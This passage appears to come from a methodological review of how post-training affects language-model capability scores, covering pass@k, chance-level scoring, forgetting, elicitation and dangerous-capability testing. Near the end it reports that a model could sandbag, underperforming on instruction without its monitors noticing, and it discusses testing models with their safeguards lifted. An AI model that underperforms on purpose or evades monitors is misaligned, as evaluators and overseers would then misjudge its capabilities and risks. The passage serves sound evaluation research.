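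The design is strong because it tests a specific explanation that the results could contradict. The team also checked whether their way of reading the outputs affected the comparison. The base model often generated extra lists and rules after answering, so they cut each output where the first extra example began. When they scored only the first line instead, the results were 0.384 and 0.374, which still show no clear disadvantage for the tuned model.

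However, equal F1 scores can hide a change in the type of error. F1 is twice the number of correct words found, divided by the number listed plus the number that should be there. The averages imply that the base model found about 2.6 correct words per list, or 53% of them, and the tuned model about 2.2, or 46%. The tuned model also listed fewer wrong words, which offset the loss in F1. This estimate is rough because it uses averages rather than individual lists, but it suggests that tuning may have made omissions a little more common. Because the paper is mainly about omissions, the share of correct words found would be a more useful measure here than F1.

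The scores are also close to chance. A model that picked 8.5 of the 15 words at random would find about 2.8 correct ones and get an F1 of about 0.41. Picking 6.78 at random would give about 0.38. The real chance levels are probably somewhat lower, because rules differ in how many words they accept. Still, with the plain prompt, neither version clearly did much better than random picking. Even if tuning had destroyed the base model's ability to select the right words, the score would hardly have changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is weaker than their main one, which the same tuned model used to reach 0.657 on judging.

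The base model may also have had some tuning. The team treats it as a model that has never been trained to give short answers, but Qwen's developers have included instruction data in pretraining. If that data taught the model how to end a list, the base version would already have learned this before the later training. The experiment is good evidence that the later training didn't create the problem in this one pair. Testing the effect of instruction data in general would require a base model that was trained on very little of it.

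### A score that stops at zero

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know how common things are in the US population. One task covers how the share of people with diabetes varies by age, sex and income. They took the correct shares from large national surveys and compared the base and tuned versions of five models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 94 tasks. In every pair, the tuned version matched or beat the base version overall, but tuned versions did worse on some individual tasks, including several for DeepSeek and Gemma 3.

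All the models did poorly. The highest-scoring tuned model averaged 17 out of 100 when the researchers used the probability it gave each answer, and 33 when they asked it to choose a range for the share. On 63 of the tasks, using the population's overall rate for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues therefore conclude that instruction tuning is not a key factor in this kind of knowledge.

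Their scoring rule makes it hard to detect harm from tuning. The score for a task is

$$S=100\times\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}}\right)$$

Here *D*_model is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the survey's. *D*_guess is the same distance for the better of two crude guesses. One gives every group a probability of 50%, and the other gives every group 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the overall rate. Any model that does worse than the better guess scores zero.

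On any task where the base model scores zero, tuning can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Suppose the true rate is 10% in every group. The better guess is 0%, which is off by 10 points. A base model that answers 25% is off by 15 points, more than the guess, so it scores zero. If the tuned version answers 60%, its error more than triples to 50 points, but its score is still zero. If it answers 5% instead, its score rises to 50.

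This affects the main comparison, because tuning raised some tasks from zero to a positive score. The scores would show those gains but not any losses on other tasks where the base model started at zero. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,500 short stories about people, written to match a survey on drug use. When asked for the shares directly, both models scored zero on all 33 of the more detailed drug-use tasks, before and after training. The models could have improved modestly, stayed the same or become much worse. The distances, which the researchers had to calculate to get the scores, would show which happened.

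The models answered by choosing lettered options, so post-training could also hide a loss of knowledge about the population by making a model better at using the letters. Neither problem undermines the narrower claim that tuning didn't cause most of the shortfall, because the base models scored no higher overall.

### Two results from the same group of models

That narrower claim also has good support in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, where the base models already fell far short of the 95% agreement between two halves of the human data. The one family that training changed significantly was Llama-3.1, and it improved. A tuned model's shortfall can be split into two parts:

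$$\underbrace{95-\text{tuned}}_{\text{total shortfall}}=\underbrace{(95-\text{base})}_{\text{already in the base model}}+\underbrace{(\text{base}-\text{tuned})}_{\text{added by tuning}}$$

Suppose both versions of a model are right 60% of the time, but tuning changed whether the model was right on 30% of the 141 differences. The inherited shortfall is 35 points. The margin of error on the part added by tuning is about 9 points, even if all the differences are independent. Tuning might therefore have lowered or raised the model's accuracy by several points, but it is very unlikely to account for most of the shortfall. A study can thus give good evidence that a failure is mainly inherited without showing whether tuning helped or hurt.

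The models also had little room to get worse. Randomly guessing the direction of a difference is right half the time, and the weakest base model scored only about 4 points above that.

The researchers did find a penalty from tuning on a different measure, which compared the models' answer probabilities with the distribution of answers in US surveys. They used eight groups of checkpoints that largely overlap with the seven pairs. In six of the eight, the checkpoint that reacted most strongly to a description of the respondent fitted the human answers worse than the one they would have chosen by its fit on other questions. The most reactive checkpoint was always a tuned one. The largest loss was 1.41 nats (units of prediction error on a logarithmic scale), for Qwen2.5, where the choice was between the base and tuned versions. The tuned version gave the human answers only about a quarter as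 much probability as the base version, on a geometric average.

Most of this loss came from probabilities that were too extreme. When the researchers adjusted each checkpoint with a single temperature fitted to human answers, the loss from choosing the more reactive checkpoint fell to at most 0.005 nats in all eight groups. This adjustment makes the probabilities more or less extreme but can't change which of two groups is more likely to give an answer, so the mistakes about direction remained in both base and tuned models. Post-training made some models overconfident about survey answers, but it didn't create most of their errors about how groups differ.

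### Checking that the test could find harm

A researcher who wants to show that post-training didn't cause a failure can first check whether the test would detect such damage. Medical researchers call this a *positive control*: they test their method on a case with a known effect to see whether it finds the effect. For a benchmark, the researcher could damage copies of the base model by different amounts, perhaps by fine-tuning them on wrong answers, and run the same test on each. If a badly damaged copy scores as well as the original, a tie between the base and tuned models is very little evidence that tuning did no damage.

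Some of these checks need no training. For the population benchmark, the researchers could move all of a base model's estimates 10 points further from the truth and recalculate its scores. A task whose score stays at zero can't help show that tuning was harmless. For the word lists, they could replace the base model's choices with random words. The rough calculation from the averages suggests that its F1 would barely change, so the test needs a prompt that gets the base model clearly above chance.

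The positive control should damage the ability in question. Cutting every answer off halfway would lower most scores, but it would show only that the benchmark can detect short answers, not that it can detect lost knowledge.

If the test passes this check, the result still needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter, as with the equivalence margins described earlier. The persona study applies this standard to a different question, whether the way training changed one model's responses to personas could improve predictions about another model. In the more precise calculations for Qwen2.5, none of the 42 transfers between models showed a significant benefit over a simpler prediction. In 39 of them, the interval also excluded an improvement of 1 point or more on the study's scale, a reference size chosen in advance.

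Averaging the effect over several model pairs can also narrow the interval. If each of seven pairs had a margin of about 9 points, the average would have a margin of about 3.4, provided their errors were independent. In the persona study, they wouldn't be fully independent because every model answered the same questions, so the real margin would be wider. The average also describes only the typical effect of post-training, so gains in other pairs could cancel out a large loss caused by one developer's method.

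## Whether an ability is lost or only harder to bring out

A well-controlled comparison can find a real penalty without showing what happened to the ability behind the score. Post-training may have erased knowledge from the weights, made a correct answer less likely on each attempt, or changed a habit, such as how readily the model refuses or how soon it stops writing. For example, if a base model could name the capital of Mongolia and its tuned version gets the question wrong, a test with one answer per question can record the same zero in all three cases.

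| What tuning changed | What the tuned model does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased knowledge | Names other cities, however often and in whatever way someone asks | Many samples and prompts, then brief retraining |
| Lower chance of a correct answer | Names Ulaanbaatar once in 50 attempts | Success rate over many samples |
| Changed habit | Declines to answer, or describes the country and never names the city | A prompt or format that requires an answer |

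### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers look for rare correct answers with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a question is correct. Many use the estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They sample *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

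The denominator, C(*n*, *k*), is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* answers. The numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that a random set of *k* answers contains no correct one. With 2 correct answers among 100 and *k* = 10, this chance is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 81%, so pass@10 is 19%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives estimates that are too low on average.

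Suppose a base model succeeds on 30% of samples and its tuned version on 2%, with the same rates on every question.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Tuned model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 28.0 |
| 8 | 94.2% | 14.9% | 79.3 |
| 64 | 100.0% | 72.6% | 27.4 |
| 256 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

The gap grows to almost 80 points before it shrinks, so a study that stopped at 8 attempts would suggest a much worse loss than one that went on to 256. The last row shows that the tuned model can still produce a correct answer to nearly every question.

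If the tuned model instead succeeded 30% of the time on one question in 15 and never on the others, its score with one attempt would still be 2%, but its pass@256 would be only about 7%, 93 points behind the base model. That pattern would fit erased knowledge, or a habit that blocks the answer to most questions.

This test is stronger than the small samples in the factual-recall study because it uses more attempts, but no number of failures proves that the success rate is zero. A model that succeeds 1.2% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

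A large *k* also rewards guessing. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) points out that one correct answer earns full credit and that maths benchmarks usually don't check the reasoning. On a four-option question, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. AIME competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, yet 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one 64% of the time.

For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a *k* between 2 and 32. But at *k* = 32 the tuned model in the example still trails by 52 points, so a limit that low can make a rare ability look like a lost one. A better approach is to keep *k* large, choose tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and read some of the successful solutions.

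### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed models many attempts per problem (a large *k*) to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared models before and after this training on maths, programming and visual reasoning, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

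They also followed one training run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows its results on MATH500 and on 821 unseen problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems that also supplied the training questions.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
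| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The final loss was 5 points on Omni-MATH but only four questions, or less than 1 point, on MATH500. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, every trained model slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at *k* = 256. The loss in pass@256 is therefore less general than the paper's summary suggests, and it may depend on how long training continues.

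Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained models' lower variety explains only part of their disadvantage, which remained when the team raised these models' sampling temperature to match the base model's variety. The method can also detect a gain in coverage, since a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every *k*.

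The team concludes that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's samples on solutions it could already produce. Whether one success in 1,024 attempts counts as an ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. The team acknowledges that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, given enough attempts, but argues that 128 to 1,024 attempts is a realistic number.

One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is correct too. Checking the reasoning in thousands of samples requires a model as judge, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the judges detected few of the errors inserted into the reasoning. Their verdicts depended mostly on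 whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. The stricter measure may therefore still count lucky guesses as correct.

Other replies look for tasks on which training does produce new solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training may not. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward, and the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. Training then needs some extra structure to make the rewards informative. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages raised a model's success rate to 100% on a family of synthetic problems built to require new strategies. Longer training can also help. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a 54.8% gain on logic puzzles for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but an average gain doesn't show whether the model solved problems that had been out of reach.

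Small values of *k* have the same weakness. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search for information scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen, which the paper presents as evidence of new abilities. But if training raised the success rate on every question from 2% to 30%, the trained model would pass 51% of the questions in two attempts and the starting model only 28% in sixteen. Both models would approach 100% with enough attempts. *KARL*'s result could therefore reflect either new abilities or a large gain in reliability.

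Some 2026 evidence supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token and got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the base model solved all 29. About 24% of its single attempts were right, so these problems were already within its ability. The study also found a modest real gain in reasoning after 2,000 further training steps.

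*What Broke & Why* argues more firmly that this kind of training "does not expand" what a model can do. Its main evidence is a run on Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

Researchers may be getting different answers partly because they start from models with different abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training mostly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Earlier studies had found that random rewards, or a single training problem, could produce large gains. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested their suspicion that this happens only when the model's pass@k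 on the task is already high. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and logic, including Operation, a set of problems that define new mathematical operators, and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

| Model and task | Starting pass@k | Accuracy before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | One training problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | High | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
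| Qwen, Operation | High | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Low | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | Low | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama, Operation | High | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a gain from them suggests that the training brought out something the model could already do. The pattern fits the hypothesis well, apart from Qwen's small gain on SynLogic with random rewards. Leaked test questions can't explain all of the gains. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 40% of the time, but it never did so on Operation, where its gains were just as large.

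Single-attempt accuracy would not have predicted these results. Llama started higher on MATH500 than Qwen did on Operation, but only Qwen gained from random rewards. With correct rewards, Qwen also improved greatly on SynLogic, where it had almost always failed. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than improve what a model already does well, although the accuracy figures don't show how many of those puzzles Qwen could already have solved with hundreds of attempts.

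### A gap that disappears under a lenient grader

The grader matters more as *k* grows, because every extra attempt is another chance for it to accept a wrong answer. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a case from a repeated evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The study calls the instruct model the "base", although it had already gone through post-training. Each version wrote 128 answers to each of 421 Python problems.

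In the original evaluation, fewer than 1% of the answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, the starting model was unchanged, but 63% and 67% of the trained versions' answers were invalid, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. Fetanat had a larger language model score the answers by reading the code, and also scored them by running the code on strict tests. The table shows the starting model's lead over the version trained on a judge's rewards.

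| Attempts (*k*) | Model judge | Model judge, valid Python only | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 56.3 | 22.3 |
| 32 | 2.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| 128 | 0.7 | 30.6 | 15.9 |

At *k* = 128, the 95% interval for the lead is −1.2 to 2.6 points when the judge scores the programs, so the judge's scores no longer separate the two versions. When the code is run instead, the interval is 12.1 to 20.0 points. The judge had accepted 61% of the invalid programs, and with 128 attempts it accepted at least one program for almost every problem. A researcher who saw only the judge's scores might conclude that the trained model had kept its ability and only become less reliable.

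The 16-point gap under strict testing doesn't prove that the ability was lost. On 105 of the 421 problems, all 128 of the trained model's answers were invalid. If an otherwise correct program has one bracket too many, the model may still be able to solve the problem. Removing the extra brackets and running the programs again would help show whether the model lost programming skill or only adds extra brackets.

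The incident also doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the damage. Fetanat couldn't confirm that the model files and software settings matched those of the original evaluation, so a corrupted file or a loading error is possible. The strict tests are also flawed, since one of the two benchmarks doesn't give the model the function name its tests require. In a separate run, supplying the names raised the starting model's pass@128 on that benchmark from 12% to 79%.

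### Questions lost and questions gained

An average can stay the same while a model loses some answers and gains others. For example, in Yue and colleagues' results for a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that the starting model had not and failed on four that the starting model had solved, so five results changed for a net loss of three.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted such changes in nearly 30 pairs of checkpoints, calling a change from right to wrong *forgetting* and a change from wrong to right *backward transfer*. They argue that gains in knowledge shouldn't cancel out losses, because knowing about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

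Some changes are luck. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *m* options, each correct guess comes with *m* − 1 wrong ones on average. With an accuracy of *a*, the share of questions it gets right by luck is therefore (1 − *a*)/(*m* − 1). Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{m-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

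They subtract this from the observed forgetting and treat negative results as zero. The correction for backward transfer works the same way.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after tuning, but 100 answers change from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. By the formula, it guessed about 67 answers correctly before tuning and would get 20% of those wrong afterward, so about 13 of the right-to-wrong changes are due to chance. The corrected forgetting is 87 questions, or 8.7% of the total.

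That correction is probably too small. The formula assumes that questions the model guessed right are no more likely than others to go wrong afterward. But if the model still doesn't know those 67 answers, it will get about 75% of them wrong when it guesses again. Chance would then explain about 50 of the changes, leaving only about 50 that need another explanation. Harmon and colleagues also tried a measure that requires repeated runs to agree, and it ranked the benchmarks similarly. The similar ranking supports their comparisons between models and subjects more than their exact estimates of forgetting.

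They tested each pair on up to about 100 sets of questions, with at least three runs per set. They call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

| Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, largest in maths |
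| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Large in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, little data | Low | Low, except in maths problems with open answers |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, much data | Varied | Varied |

Larger models usually forgot less. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting, while models trained on a narrow range of subjects forgot more than those trained on a mix. The comparisons use existing models that differ in many ways, so they can't establish that the narrow range of subjects caused the extra forgetting. The culture category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so its results are less general than its name suggests.

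### Trying to bring the ability back

Harmon and colleagues warn that when a model's answer changes from right to wrong, it may mean only that the test no longer brings out the knowledge. The easiest way to check is to add solved examples to the prompt. They tested models that had extra pretraining on code or maths. With a chat template and no examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few examples. A coding model asked about a US president might reply with a program that contained the answer, which the extraction software then missed.

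The weights were the same in both tests, and a few examples can't supply the answers to hundreds of other factual questions, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the model. The inference is weaker for a skill, because solved examples can teach a method as well as a format. Harmon and colleagues suggest using examples that show the question-and-answer layout but contain no relevant content. The base model should get the same examples, since they may raise its score too.

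If prompting fails, the researcher can retrain the tuned model briefly. For facts, a good design is to train it on half the questions it now gets wrong and test it on the other half. Learning the capital of Peru doesn't reveal the capital of Mongolia, so if the model also recovers answers it wasn't retrained on, the weights probably still contained them. The researcher should also retrain a copy on unrelated questions in the same format. If that copy recovers equally well, the problem was the format.

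The one-problem experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how quickly training can bring out an existing ability. Training Qwen on one maths problem for 300 steps produced about four fifths of the MATH500 gain from training on the full set. Training on one logic puzzle improved results on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. Neither model had lost these abilities through earlier tuning, so the experiment doesn't directly test recovery.

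Fast recovery suggests that the ability remained, but the model may have relearned it. A model that has forgotten long division but can still multiply and subtract may need very few examples to learn it again. To judge what counts as fast, researchers can give the same training to a similar model that never had the ability, perhaps an early pretraining checkpoint. If both models learn at the same speed, the result is no evidence that the tuned model kept anything. If the tuned model learns faster, it kept something useful, though this could be the related skills rather than the ability itself.

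Slow recovery doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because the training method may be unsuitable. The models failed all 16 initial attempts at one of Wu and colleagues' puzzles, which left the reinforcement-learning algorithm with nothing to learn from. Supervised training on written solutions avoids this problem, but makes it more likely that the model is learning the skill from scratch.

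## What a condition-dependent penalty supports in claims about capability

Suppose a tuned model matches its base model on short arithmetic problems but scores 30 points lower on long ones. People could report this as a claim about the product, the model's limits, one training step, or that step's general effect on capability. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

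### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The released model performs badly on this task | Its score on a representative sample of items, tested the way people use it |
| The underlying model can't do the task | Failure despite a thorough search over prompts, many samples and brief retraining, with refusals ruled out |
| This training step lowers performance on this task | Checkpoints from before and after the step, tested on the same items with interfaces that suit both |
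| This training step lowers capability in general | Losses across a wide range of tasks that remain after better elicitation |

In the InstructGPT results, the largest plain PPO model did badly on DROP without solved examples but much better with a few, so the low score was not the limit of what it could do. Post-training lowered its DROP score both with and without examples, but its accuracy on RTE rose, so post-training didn't lower every ability.

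A claim about general capability is the hardest to support, because no set of benchmarks covers every task. Researchers can make the claim testable by limiting it to a narrower field, such as school mathematics, and sampling tasks from across that field.

### Why a success tells us more than a failure

A model can do a task if some reasonable prompt and sampling method will get it to. One success shows this, as long as the model didn't guess the answer or see it in training, but one failure shows only that a particular prompt and sampling method didn't work. Claiming that a model can't do a task means claiming that every reasonable method would fail, including those that nobody has tried.

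A claim of ability should still include the success rate, since an ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little practical use.

A model can also have relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Merrill and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. This is evidence that the model forecasts such a series badly when asked this way, not that it lacks the knowledge that hyperinflations can end.

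A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence if the test was likely to reveal the ability. Suppose that before testing we think a model is 50% likely to have the ability. If the test would reveal it 80% of the time, a failure should lower our estimate to 17%, but if the test would reveal it only 20% of the time, a failure should lower our estimate only to 44%. Repeating the test with nearly identical prompts adds little evidence, because they will tend to fail for the same reason.

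### How the mix of items sets the average

When a penalty occurs in only one regime, the benchmark's average depends on how many of its items come from that regime. If *w* is the share of items from the affected regime, then

$$\text{change in benchmark score}=(1-w)\times\text{change elsewhere}+w\times\text{change in affected regime}$$

The table applies this to a 30-point penalty. In the last column, tuning also raises the model's score on all the other items by 5 points.

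| Share of items from the affected regime | Other items unchanged | Other items gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | +1.5 |
| 25% | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 50% | −15 | −12.5 |

Every row compares the same two checkpoints. If tuning changes scores only in the affected regime, the reported penalty is 3 points on one benchmark and 15 on another. If tuning also raises scores by 5 points elsewhere, the overall effect is a gain when less than about 14% of the items come from the affected regime and a loss when more do, so one team could report that tuning helped and another that it hurt.

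A penalty can also be hard to detect statistically when the affected regime makes up a small share of the benchmark. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 200 items come from that regime. After tuning, the model gets 6 of those 20 newly wrong and none newly right, while on the other 180 it gets 12 newly wrong and 12 newly right. The whole benchmark then shows 18 losses and 12 gains, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. On the 20 affected items, a split of 6 to 0 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The smaller test is fair only if researchers chose the regime before seeing the results, because a search through enough subsets will turn up a split like that by luck.

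A user who wants one number can weight each regime by how often it occurs in their own work. A company that rarely needs long arithmetic would get a different average from one that needs it every day, and each average would be right for that company's purposes.

### The GPT-4 comparison

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's base version with its RLHF version on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams. The base version averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

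The narrower claim, that average accuracy barely changed on exams like these, has good support. If we treat the 28 exams as a sample of similar exams, the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −2.3 to +2.9 points. OpenAI also put solved questions in the prompt, which helps a base model with the format.

The average is flat, but individual exam scores changed in both directions. The base version did better on 15 of the 28 exams. After post-training, the score on AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and the score on AMC 12, a mathematics contest, rose from 20% to 32%. Some of these changes are probably noise. AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the gain there is three correct answers.

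OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of sampling those answers probably favored the model better at following instructions. That was reasonable, but it limits the comparison to one answer format.

Post-training did clearly harm calibration. A model is well *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. On part of MMLU, the average gap between probability and accuracy rose from under 1 percentage point in the base version to about 7 in the post-trained one. Accuracy can stay the same while calibration worsens, because accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest probability. If a model is right 70% of the time and tuning raises the probability of its top choice from 70% to 95% on every question, it will give the same answers with far too much confidence. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, RLHF produced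 a large gain.

So post-training left one measure roughly unchanged, worsened another and improved a third. The exam average is good evidence against a large general loss of exam knowledge, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's broader conclusion about capability.

### Testing dangerous capabilities without refusals

The difference between poor performance and inability matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model may refuse questions it could answer, and someone who got around the refusals could get the answers. Developers therefore try to test what the model could do without its safeguards.

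Developers can switch off safeguards that are separate from the model, such as filters that block certain requests, but the model may still refuse because of its training. For the biological tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards against harmful use, along with several snapshots from training. It reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling. The highest of several noisy scores will usually be a little too high, but overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it.

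Anthropic's tests of harmful influence campaigns show why it is useful to test a helpful-only version as well. The released model refused the tasks, which left open whether it could have done them. The helpful-only version was still well below the capability needed to run such a campaign on its own, so refusals alone don't explain the low score.

Results with and without safeguards can support different rankings. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but about equally capable with them. The first result is more relevant to the risk of someone bypassing the safeguards, and the second to the risk from ordinary access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas, while Mythos 5 has the relevant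 safeguards lifted. If Fable 5 fails a biology test because a safeguard blocks the task, the failure isn't evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability.

Successes in a test without safeguards can establish that a model has an ability. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% without production safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The previous model scored 78.5%. A test of the public product might miss this ability. Because the new score is at the ceiling, this benchmark can't show how much further the ability extends.

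*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's system card on another way of handling refusals. In some tests of dual-use knowledge, OpenAI counts detected refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper bound on capability. This method can make a model look more capable just because it refuses more often. Suppose an older model passes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 10, while a newer one passes 60, fails 15 and refuses 25. The upper bound rises from 70% to 85%, although both models passed the same number of tasks. The post suggests that a few of Astra's large gains arose this way. A rise in the upper bound is therefore poor evidence of a new ability, although a low bound is still useful evidence of safety.

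Developers also look for less obvious signs that a model held back. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of that model and had another model check them for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers. Such checks may miss deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperformed in ordinary tests, but it does make a clean transcript weaker evidence that a model failed because it lacked the ability.

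Removing refusals also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested how short openings affect the Olmo 3 base model's answers, including its refusals. The study scored refusal and harm separately, because a model that doesn't refuse may still repeat the request or go off topic. A capability test therefore has to grade whether the model completed the task.

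Even a helpful model may need a better setup. Anthropic says that expert researchers find it difficult and error-prone to get the most scientific help out of a model. On its automated biology tests, Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. The company then gave both models a 24-hour protein-design project that called for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

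Anthropic cites this among its reasons for judging Opus 5 the less capable of the two at developing novel weapons. The project is relevant because it covers long, open-ended work that the shorter tests leave out. But the comparison consists of three runs, and the Opus runs used an early snapshot. The comparison supports the claim that Opus 5 did worse with this setup. It is unknown whether Opus 5 could have finished with, say, a strict limit on checking.

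The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Outside tests like this help check a developer's own results, but the institute can only draw conclusions about the version and safeguards it was given.

### What outsiders can infer without the base model

Most outside researchers have access only to the released model. They can measure how well it performs, and its successes give a minimum for what it can do. If a different prompt raises a low score, they can conclude that the first prompt was partly responsible for the low score. But they can't measure the effect of a training step without a score from before that step.

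Comparing two releases doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because a developer may have changed the base model, the data and the post-training at once. Published scores may also not be comparable. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. It also says that readers shouldn't generally compare scores across system cards, since its graders, datasets and policies change. In September 2026 it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. An outsider who had used the original scores as evidence about training would have attributed the effect of that error to training.

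If a developer lets outsiders fine-tune a model, they can test whether a missing ability returns quickly. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous autonomous behavior without fine-tuning access. The LessWrong discussion *GPT-4* quotes OpenAI as saying that the center also didn't have the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' limitations. The center's failure to find an ability was therefore weak evidence that the released model lacked it.

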